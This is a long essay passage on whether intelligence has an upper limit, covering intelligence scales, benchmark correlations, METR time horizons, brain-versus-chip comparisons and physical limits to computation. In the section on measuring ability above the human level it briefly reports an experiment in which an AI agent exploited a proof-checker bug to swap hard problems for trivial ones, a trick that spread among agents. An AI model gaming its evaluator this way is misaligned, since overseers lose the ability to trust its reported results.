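Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea of a scale of intelligence. In an essay summarised by The New Atlantis, he wrote that intelligence is "not a single dimension" and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He describes a range of possible minds with many separate abilities, and gives the example of a squirrel, which is better than people at remembering where it buried thousands of nuts. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, Kelly (2026) hopes that experiments on artificial minds will reveal the components of intelligence. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane also finds the concept of intelligence problematic and thinks AI developers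 understand it too narrowly.

Current AI models fit Kelly's view fairly well, since they are still much better at some tasks than at others. Genewein and colleagues expect that, if progress stays this uneven, the first system to match the median person at most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman at many of them.

But "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning without a single scale. In the example above, the ranking of A and B depends on the weights because each is better at something. An agent that earned 0.95 on all three tasks would beat both whatever the weights. The definition of superintelligence as far outperforming humans at nearly all cognitive tasks is similar, since few reasonable weightings could reverse such a ranking. This approach requires a limited list of tasks, because Leike and Hutter prove that over all computable environments no agent is at least as good as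 another everywhere and better somewhere. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes its rival.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, makes a narrower objection, which still allows intelligence to be ranked. Following the psychologist Joel Michell, Brock argues that a quantity must be additive as well as ordered, so that a larger amount consists of smaller ones. A length of two metres consists of two one-metre lengths, but an IQ of 140 doesn't consist of two IQs of 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

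Brock objects to extrapolating trends in intelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared successive models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a clever high schooler, and extrapolated from that progression. Brock's objection is that a straight line through these levels has no definite meaning unless the steps between them have a definite size. The objection is sound, but it doesn't rule out a maximum, because a ranking can have a top without having units. It also doesn't apply to limits on particular tasks, because error rates and completion times are ordinary numbers.

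### Correlated abilities in people and machines

The main evidence for treating intelligence as one thing comes from correlations between scores on different mental tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well on one test tended to do well on others. He attributed this to a common factor, which psychologists call g. It typically accounts for somewhat less than half of the variation in people's scores on a varied set of tests. An IQ score is therefore a useful summary, although two people with the same IQ can have quite different strengths.

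The g factor describes differences among people, who all have the same kind of brain. It doesn't prove that a single mechanism produces the test scores, and the correlation between them could vanish in a different kind of mind. Legg and Hutter describe a machine made up only of programs for typical IQ questions, which might get a respectable score and be almost useless for anything else.

AI models show a similar pattern. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single statistical component explained about 80% of the variation in language models' results on a set of common benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues recommend "benchmark stitching", which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The method assigns each model a single ability level and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best predict the observed results. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new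 one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

The benchmark correlations are weaker evidence for one underlying ability than they look. A developer with a larger budget usually trains a model on more text of every kind, so the model's scores in law and chemistry could rise together even if the two skills had nothing in common. Researchers also tend to choose benchmark tasks that are easy to set and mark. The common factor is still useful for forecasting as long as developers keep building models in roughly the same way.

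### Measuring ability above the human level

Most tests become uninformative well before the systems taking them reach a ceiling on ability. Suppose one system gets one question in a thousand wrong and another gets one in a million wrong. On a 100-question exam, the first has a 90% chance of a perfect score and the second has a 99.99% chance, so both will usually get a perfect score. A harder exam would help, but somebody has to write it and know the answers.

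Genewein and colleagues call this difficulty the "Evaluation Problem". Above the human level, examiners can no longer compare a system's answers with human solutions, and people cannot judge enough of them by hand. Automatic marking is fast, but systems can exploit its faults. In one experiment they describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, so a score based on the number of accepted proofs would have risen as the work got worse. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

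The problem is less severe where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A working proof checker can verify a theorem that no person could have proved, and chess programs can play each other. Programs can also generate puzzles of any complexity. But none of these methods measures general ability. Genewein and colleagues also consider open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which require many abilities, but results are rare and hard to attribute to one system.

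METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures AI capability in human working time, which avoids the limits of a fixed exam. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025 for the best model on the older set. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

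A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task much sooner, but it often fails at tasks of that length. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and all had to succeed, the model would complete about one project in a thousand, assuming that failures were independent. The test tasks also have clearer goals and more easily checked results than most jobs.

Human time becomes a poor unit for measuring abilities far above the human level. Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence, 200,000 person-years of expert work on one problem, is about 400 million hours. At METR's doubling rate, the time horizon would reach that length in about seven years, but nobody could confirm it by timing 20,000 experts for a decade. A problem that no group of people could ever solve has no human completion time. A model that completed 60% of the tasks people can do, regardless of length, would never fall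 below the 50% success rate that defines the horizon, so its horizon would be infinite even though it failed 40% of those tasks.

### What "without bound" can mean

A change of units can make a bounded score unbounded. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a chess program whose intelligence I rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same program's intelligence rises towards infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a gain of 0.001 near the top seems small, and he doubts that anyone would experience the rise towards infinity as an explosion of intelligence.

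Improvement can also go on forever below a maximum. Leike and Hutter show that no computable agent matches AIXI's score, but that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to it. A lookup table of AIXI's actions over a long enough initial period would come that close, although nobody knows how to compile one. So for every computable agent there is a better computable one, though all their scores stay below 1.

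Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in score might decide which ones survived. The weights in the score make this more plausible. If chess could contribute no more than 10^(−301), the skills needed to design a drug or run a company might also have no effect on the first hundred decimal places. Two agents could then have practically the same score but differ enormously in how useful they would be to a hospital. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the maximum but cannot rule it out. Even if we knew the human score reliably, we would learn little from it about how much better than humans an agent could be at medicine.

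## The human brain: evidence for and against a plateau at our level

If the human brain were already close to the best possible thinking system, nobody could build a superintelligence. The brain is slow and small by engineering standards, which suggests plenty of room for improvement. But some argue that humans have already crossed the one threshold that matters, or that better brains would achieve little by themselves.

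### The brain as hardware

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest. It has about 86 billion neurons, which communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes travel along nerve fibres at about 0.5 to 120 metres per second and reach other neurons at junctions called synapses. Most estimates put the number of synapses between 10^14 and 10^15.

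*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, multiplies the brain's number of synapses by its average firing rate to estimate that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. Some human neurons can fire more than 400 times per second, but Carlsmith uses an average of only 0.1 to 1, mainly because firing takes energy. By one estimate, an average of 1.8 times per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. If a computer can reproduce the effect of each arrival with one arithmetic operation, it needs 10^13 to 10^15 operations per second. Allowing up to a hundred operations per arrival raises the top of the range to 10^17.

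Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 are necessary. A better design than the brain's might need far fewer operations. These figures are uncertain because neuroscientists understand so little about how the brain processes information. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

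The table compares the brain with the B200, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2024 for training and running AI models.

| | Human brain | One B200 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts | About 1,000 watts |
| Rate of basic steps | 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second on average, a few hundred at most | Nearly 2 billion clock cycles per second |
| Signal speed | 0.5 to 120 metres per second | About 200 million metres per second in the optical fibres between groups of chips |
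| Operations per second | 10^13 to 10^17 are plausibly enough to match it | About 4.5 × 10^15, at 8-bit precision |
| Storage | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, perhaps a few bits each | About 0.19 terabytes of fast memory |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip can do as many operations as the brain needs, but storing the brain's synapses at five bits each would fill the fast memory of roughly 300 to 3,000 chips. On the same estimate, the brain would be about ten times as energy-efficient as the chip, although both use far more energy per operation than physics requires.

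The skull and the body's energy supply limit the size of the brain, but a company can connect as many chips as it can afford. A one-gigawatt data centre could run more than 600,000 B200 chips, after allowing for cooling and networking. They would perform about 3 × 10^21 operations per second, which exceeds even the figure that Carlsmith thought more than 90% likely to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks. If AI systems of that size still do worse than people at some task, the cause is more likely to be their software or training than a lack of computing power.

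### What held evolution back

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala lists several biological limits on human intelligence. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, and a larger brain would need more food. Neurons are slow, and the tiny channels that produce their signals are unreliable. As the number of neurons grows, wiring takes up a larger share of the brain's volume. None of these limits depends on how useful more intelligence would be, so Sotala sees no obvious reason why the benefits of intelligence should start to run out at the level that human biology happens to allow.

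This argument assumes that some other design could turn more space, energy and speed into better thinking. Sotala mentions that returns may have been diminishing all along, and that evolution may have kept expanding brains because even small gains outweighed the drawbacks. Brain size alone doesn't guarantee high intelligence. Sotala cites a correlation of 0.4 between brain volume and general mental ability, which would account for 16% of the variation among people, but a larger analysis from 2015 found only 0.24, or about 6%. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, though nearly all of the elephants' neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement.

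Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. Cultures change much faster than genes, so the first species able to build a civilisation should do so before it evolves much further. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, which is only about 5% of the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

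Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, long after people had brains of modern size. The delay may have been due to climate, population or a lack of accumulated knowledge, in which case the date of the first cities is weak evidence about brains. And even if humans have only just the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, the maximum could still be close to our level.

A human brain is only three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet humans have been to the Moon. Sotala draws on the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that steady gains in intelligence cannot always have required exponentially more hardware, because that much hardware was not available to evolution. Yudkowsky also thinks that better brain organisation must have played a part. Brain size responds quickly to natural selection, so if size had been enough, evolving from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence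 would probably have taken much less time.

It is unclear how much of the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees lies in individual brains. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to about a hundred chimpanzees and a hundred children aged two and a half. The groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and causality, but the children were far better at learning from others. Human adults would have beaten the chimpanzees at everything, but they have had decades of learning from other people. If the crucial change was the ability to pass on knowledge, it may have been a one-time gain, and an equally large further improvement in the brain might not bring a similar gain.

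### From the village idiot to Einstein

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky writes that in everyday life people imagine intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Albert Einstein at the other. He draws a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He places the last two so close that they almost touch because, he argues, their brains have the same parts and differ only in minor adjustments. When he showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

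The anatomical argument is weaker than Yudkowsky needs. A mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of shared parts would put the mouse next to Einstein on his intelligence scale too. The empty stretch on the right of the scale has even less support. Yudkowsky filled it with planet-sized brains from science fiction, and he admitted that this was the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence.

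His better evidence is that the brain does badly at tasks it didn't evolve for. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes full concentration. If it takes half a minute, a brain doing the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second has used 3 × 10^16 operations on a problem that a computer solves with one operation. Physics and law are also recent inventions, and people may be nearly as inefficient at them, though nobody knows the minimum computation those subjects require.

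AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence for Hofstadter's view. In a 1957 study of research laboratories, the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive scientists were often at least ten times as productive as the least. In one year of the Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Chess ratings run from about 800 for beginners to 2800 for world champions, and programs took roughly 40 years to improve from 1300 to 2800.

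Both sides can be partly right, because small differences in ability may produce large differences in results. Shockley suggested that publishing a paper requires several separate skills, such as choosing a good problem and knowing when to stop. Someone 50% better at each of eight such skills would publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8). Two researchers could therefore be close in ability even though one had published far more.

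The width of the human range of intelligence is very weak evidence of how much room there is above it. AI Impacts makes no claim about that room and warns against inferring much from human variation. Harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether or not brains were easy to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. Similarly, the fastest people run a mile in about a quarter of the time mediocre runners need, but nobody could work out from this how fast a cheetah or a car can go.

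### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no mind can be superior to ours in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that anyone could create. On this view, machines or aliens could think faster and remember more, but humans could understand anything they could. People could also use technology to add speed and memory to their own minds.

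The argument rests partly on the theory of computation. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time can carry out any program that a computer can run. Yampolskiy says this equivalence is why some experts treat the human level as special, and he notes that it assumes infinite resources. Deutsch must also assume that understanding is a kind of computation, which most AI researchers would accept, and that human creativity is universal too, so that people can always invent the ideas a new explanation requires. Nobody has proved the second assumption, and a person can follow a program's steps without understanding it, just as a clerk could carry out every step of a calculation in quantum physics without learning any physics.

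Even if people can understand anything in principle, understanding some things may take them too long to be useful. A person who carried out one operation per second would need about 32 million years to do what a computer running at 10^15 operations per second does in one second. Similarly, an old home computer with enough external storage could in principle run a modern weather model, but it would finish the forecast long after the period it covered.

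Memory also limits what people can understand. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any flat map, they used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy of the proof, but nobody can hold all the cases in mind at once. Deutsch could reply that the strategy is the explanation and the cases are only routine checking. That reply works if every important truth has a short explanation, but some truths in biology or economics may not have one.

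Speed and memory alone could make an enormous practical difference. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates how fast a digital mind could think. Transistors can switch at least a billion times per second, and the supplement takes 100 spikes per second as the limit for neurons. Even if reproducing a single spike took 1,000 transistor operations one after another, a machine could think like a human 10,000 times as fast. It could do the thinking of a 40-year career in about a day and a half.

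The calculation leaves out the steps needed to decide whether a neuron should fire, which Yudkowsky and Soares guess would not add much more than a thousand. It also ignores the time chips spend waiting for data from memory. Today's AI models commonly produce 50 to 200 words or word fragments per second, perhaps 15 to 60 times as fast as a person speaks, so they are far from a 10,000-fold advantage. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, a mind running at the corrected speed would do a year's thinking in less than four days.

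Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects that speed isn't intelligence, since a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, and mentions people who are missing much of their brain but have nearly normal abilities. His reply makes the dog's limits less certain but gives no evidence that it could learn. On Deutsch's view, extra speed would not help a dog, because it isn't a universal explainer, whereas a sped-up human could in time understand anything. Anyone who accepts his premises should therefore expect a great deal from speed.

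### Culture, environment and nearby limits

The AI researcher François Chollet made a different case for a plateau in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture, and that most of what people can do depends on language, books and tools that others created. In his view, a much better brain in the same surroundings would soon meet limits unrelated to the brain. As evidence, he noted that many highly influential scientists had IQs in the 120s or 130s, and said there was no sign that people with an IQ of 170 achieve more than those with an IQ of 130.

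Sotala reports results from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth that contradict this last claim. The study has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people, most in the top 1% of ability.

| Outcome | General population | Lowest quarter of the top 1% | Highest quarter of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | About 1% | 20% | 32% |
| Tenure at a top-50 US university | Not given | 0.4% | 3% |
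| At least one patent | 1% | 3.8% | 7.5% |

In a group selected for ability at the level of one person in 10,000, 19% had patents. So ability still makes a difference among people who are all far above average and share much the same culture. Part of the gap may come from the better teachers and opportunities that high scorers attract. The number of tenured posts is also fixed, so raising everyone's ability would not increase the number of people who get tenure.

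Chollet's broader point is still sound, because a genius born 20,000 years ago could not have built a computer. But it applies less strongly to AI. A model trained on a large share of the world's writing starts with more of human culture than any person could absorb, and many copies working together could build a culture of their own. Chollet would expect even such a group to progress gradually, as science has done despite a huge increase in the number of scientists.

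Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and argued only against runaway growth. He sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to the limits of intelligence, but equally little reason to suppose that those limits must be far above us. Complex systems can have limits that nobody would predict from physics. His example is Dunbar's number, according to which people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Improvements could also shrink without a system reaching any such limit. If the first improvement adds half to a system's intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence never quite doubles.

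Dunbar's number is an awkward example, however, because it comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, which suggests that a larger brain would raise the limit. Walsh also concedes that the physical limits for electronic machines are probably much higher than those for brains. His claim of ignorance is therefore hard to maintain for speed and memory, where machines are demonstrably far ahead of humans, but it is much more reasonable for the quality of thinking, where nobody has a good measure of how far we are from the best.

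### Which parts of skill could improve

Sotala tries to make the question of quality more manageable by asking what experts do. He divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation. In one of his examples, a fire lieutenant sprayed water on a kitchen fire and felt uneasy when it had little effect. The room was also too hot and too quiet for such a small fire. The lieutenant ordered his crew out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He had recognised that the situation didn't fit the pattern of a kitchen fire. With more time, he might have worked out the cause by simulating how a fire below the floor would behave.

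Mental simulation seems to have the clearest room for improvement. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, whose work Sotala draws on, people's simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, probably because of the limits of working memory. Computer models can handle tens of thousands of variables, but even a few more than people usually manage can help. One professor predicted the course of Poland's move to a market economy fairly well by considering inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, while less skilled experts named only the first two and couldn't simulate anything. The professor's main mistake was expecting the government to close unproductive factories more ruthlessly than it did, and a larger model could have included political caution as a fourth factor.

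A machine would need better algorithms as well as more storage to gain this ability. Sotala points out that human working memory differs from a computer's memory and may depend on how well a person separates relevant information from irrelevant.

In pattern recognition, a machine can learn from far more cases than a person could see in a lifetime, and it may also learn more from each one. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move and studying why they were wrong, but this is too tiring to do for long. A machine could do the same with everything it reads. But experts need feedback and a subject with stable patterns. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers tend to gain little skill from experience, partly because they seldom get quick, clear feedback. A superintelligence could find subtler patterns than people do, but only in subjects that have them.

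### AI's passage through the human range

If people were close to a general ceiling, machines should improve more slowly as they approached the level of the best humans. Chess shows no such slowdown. Programs took about 40 years to rise from a rating of 1300 to 2800, or nearly 40 points per year. In the 29 years since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best engines have gained roughly another 1,000 points, or about 35 per year, though ratings from such different periods and opponents are only loosely comparable.

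The time AI takes to cross the range of human ability varies widely between tasks. AI Impacts found that computers took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at Go, and about 20 years to reach a high professional level at the video game StarCraft. In image classification they took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Language models have crossed much of the range in mathematics almost as quickly. In 2021 a leading model solved only about half of a set of grade-school word problems. By July 2025 experimental models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

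Broader measures don't show a slowdown in 2025 and 2026 either. METR's time horizons have recently been doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the six years up to March 2025.

Spending on AI grew very quickly over the same period, so each unit of effort may have bought less improvement than before, even though progress per year did not slow. Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics, games and software, where a program can check the answer, so a model can learn without copying human examples. A plateau near the human level is more likely in work such as management or literary criticism, where models learn mainly from human examples and judgements. But it would be hard to tell whether such a plateau came from a limit on intelligence or from a lack of better teachers.

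## A one-kilogram computer: the limits set by energy and quantum physics

Physics limits how much any machine can calculate. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd worked out these limits for a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre, roughly the size and weight of a laptop. His figures depend only on constants of nature, such as the speed of light, so no engineer could improve on them. They are also far out of reach, and ordinary computers will first run into a different limit, the heat that comes from erasing information.

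### Energy and speed

To calculate, a computer must change between states that a measurement can reliably tell apart. Physicists call such quantum states orthogonal. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, takes at least a time h/(4E) to reach an orthogonal state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds.

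The proof is short, and *Spacetime foam* (2008) reproduces it. Any quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies E_n, each with a probability p_n. Each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy, so the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

S(t) = sum of p_n × exp(−2πi E_n t/h).

The two states are orthogonal when S(t) = 0. For every x from zero upwards, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = 2πE_n t/h and averaging over the energies gives

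real part of S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) × imaginary part of S.

When S is zero, both of its parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1, and t must be at least h/4E.

A machine that moves to an orthogonal state with every operation can therefore perform at most 4E/h operations per second. Lloyd counts all the energy in the computer's mass, E = mc^2, which is 9.0 × 10^16 joules for one kilogram. The limit is then 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, about 10^35 times the rate of one Nvidia B200 chip. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly.

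Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962. Its usual form is mc^2/h, or 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd mentions criticisms that Bremermann misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) also describes Bremermann's treatment as largely disputed. The Margolus-Levitin theorem provides a sounder argument for a limit of about the same size.

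Even so, the theorem doesn't strictly imply Lloyd's limit, because a computation need not reach an orthogonal state at every step. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described a quantum system spread over many steps of a computation at once, so each step changes its state only slightly. The system passes through about three orthogonal states however long the computation is, and its speed per unit of energy has no upper limit. But the clock that keeps the steps in order needs an extra quantum bit for each step, so the machine has to grow with the computation. Jordan concludes that a real speed limit also depends on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast it can send that information. Gravity may lower the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computation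 and a billion times lower for serial computation.

### Entropy and memory

A system with W distinguishable states can store log2 W bits. Entropy measures the same thing in other units: S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The largest possible memory is therefore the largest possible entropy divided by k ln 2. Lloyd estimates this maximum by imagining the whole kilogram turned into light that fills the litre. The light would have a temperature of 590 million degrees and an entropy of 4E/3T, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Including other kinds of particles would change the answer little, because even 10,000 times as many kinds would give only ten times the memory.

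The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981, is more general. It applies to any object with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R:

bits ≤ 4π^2 RE/(hc ln 2).

This bound allows a one-kilogram, one-litre sphere to hold 1.6 × 10^42 bits, about 75 billion times Lloyd's estimate. The bound is so loose here because only black holes reach it, and a one-kilogram black hole is far smaller than a litre. Its radius is 1.5 × 10^−27 metres, so it could store only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about five million gigabytes.

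### Why the machine would be a fireball

Lloyd's computer has to convert all its matter into energy, because energy in the form of atoms' mass can't be used for computation. It would then contain as much energy as 21 million tonnes of TNT release when they explode, at a pressure of about 300 trillion atmospheres. No known material could contain it, and someone would also have to control the exact state of every bit.

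The computer would also have to get rid of the disorder that errors introduce, which it could do only by radiating it from its surface. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10 billion operations. Even at that rate, it would need a power supply of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output.

A black hole would make an even less practical computer. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, find that errors would probably ruin even this calculation. The number of operations in a black hole's lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, but its storage capacity grows only with the square, so it can hold a record of its errors only if they are extremely rare. For one kilogram,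 the error rate would have to be below roughly one in 10^15. Reading the answer from the escaping radiation might also be impossibly hard.

Quantum computers already store bits on single atoms and flip them as fast as the Margolus-Levitin theorem allows for the tiny energies involved. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped it 10^15 times per second, the computer would perform 10^40 operations per second. Getting data in and out would then be a bottleneck, since reading even 1% of those bits at 10^12 bits per second would take about 3,000 years.

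### Landauer's principle

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off heat when it erases information. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one. If a machine resets a bit to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, the difference has to survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum for each erased bit is

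kT ln 2,

where T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues came close to this minimum by erasing a bit that they had stored in the position of a microscopic glass bead.

A machine that runs on 20 watts, like the brain, can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. A colder computer would need less energy per bit, but on Earth its refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

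Real systems use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's central estimate, each operation uses enough energy to erase about seven million bits at that limit. Each 16-bit operation on a B200 chip uses enough to erase about 150 million. Ordinary arithmetic has to erase some bits, because adding two 8-bit numbers replaces 16 bits with about eight. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) allows ten erasures per 8-bit operation and concludes that chips could become about three million times as efficient before they reach Landauer's limit.

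### How much conventional chips can improve

Conventional chips will probably stop improving well before that. A bit stored with only kT ln 2 of energy would flip at random all the time, so a reliable transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. Each arithmetic operation also switches many transistors, and sending signals along the wires between them takes more energy. Moving one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), four times as much as a 16-bit calculation, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

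Ho and colleagues estimated how little energy transistors and wires could use. They assumed 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules per transistor switch and 30 to 3,000 switches for each 4-bit operation, and estimated ranges for the length, voltage and capacitance of the wires. They then drew many random combinations from these ranges. Their central estimate is that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. In a summary of the work, they give a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

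The efficiency of such chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years from 2023. The B200 already provides some of that improvement, since it is about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 at 16-bit precision.

| | Operations per joule | Operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| B200 chip, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^13 |
| Human brain, Carlsmith's central estimate | 5 × 10^13 | 10^15 |
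| Best conventional chip, central estimate by Ho and colleagues, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 5.8 × 10^15 |
| Landauer's limit, at ten erasures per 8-bit operation | 3.5 × 10^19 | 7 × 10^20 |

If these estimates are right, conventional chips can overtake the brain in energy efficiency. Reilly and Lloyd are more pessimistic about digital chips, describing a 100,000-fold efficiency gap between AI and the brain, and they think further progress needs machines that work more like biochemistry. But they compare the power needed to train a language model with the power needed to run a brain. A model is trained once, and many copies can then use the result.

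### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the input can be recovered from the output. AND gives 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. With random inputs, AND loses about 1.2 bits on average.

A computer can avoid the loss by keeping enough information to undo each step. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

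Keeping everything would soon fill the memory, and clearing it would produce the heat the method was supposed to avoid. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a solution. The computer runs the calculation, copies the answer and then runs backwards until its working memory returns to its initial state. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* compares this to a hiker retracing their steps and removing every trace of their visit. Any computation can run this way, so in principle there is no minimum heat per operation.

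The method has three main drawbacks. The first is a trade-off between memory and time. Running backwards doubles the number of steps, and the computer still has to store a record of every step until it starts running backwards. Bennett later showed how to save memory by erasing and recomputing intermediate results in stages. In the simplest version, a calculation of 1,024 stages needs only 11 saved states, but the computer has to run 59,049 stages, counting those run backwards.

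Reversible circuits also have to run slowly. A conventional chip charges a wire abruptly and wastes about as much energy as it stores there. Raising the voltage gradually wastes less, and doubling the time taken roughly halves the loss. Ten circuits that each run at a tenth of the speed could do the same work as one fast circuit with a tenth of the heat, but they would cost more to build.

Finally, errors still produce heat. Reilly and Lloyd show that if each step has a small probability e of error, the computer must remove about e × log2(1/e) bits of disorder per step, and removing each bit releases the minimum heat set by Landauer's principle. The total grows with the length of the calculation. With one error in a thousand steps, this is about a hundredth of a bit per step. With one in 10^15, it is about 5 × 10^−14 bits, so a very reliable machine could produce far less heat than ordinary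 erasure does.

Reversible hardware is still at an early stage. In August 2025 Vaire Computing, a London company, tested a reversible chip called Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. According to eeNews Europe, its logic consisted of simple shift registers and adders. FirstPrinciples mentions theoretical estimates of up to a 4,000-fold gain over conventional chips and says that Vaire hopes to have a competitive product by 2027 or 2028. A 30% saving is weak evidence for gains that large, but it shows that a chip can recover energy with its power supply on board.

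### The energy cost of intelligent computation

Some researchers have tried to turn limits on computation into limits on intelligence. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, scores a system by its weighted performance on a list of tasks and asks how much power each point of the score requires. He assumes that the score I is at most a constant a times N, the number of irreversible bit operations that the system performs. If hardware uses F times Landauer's minimum for each operation, the power P over a time t is FNkT ln 2/t, and so

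P/I ≥ FkT ln 2/(at).

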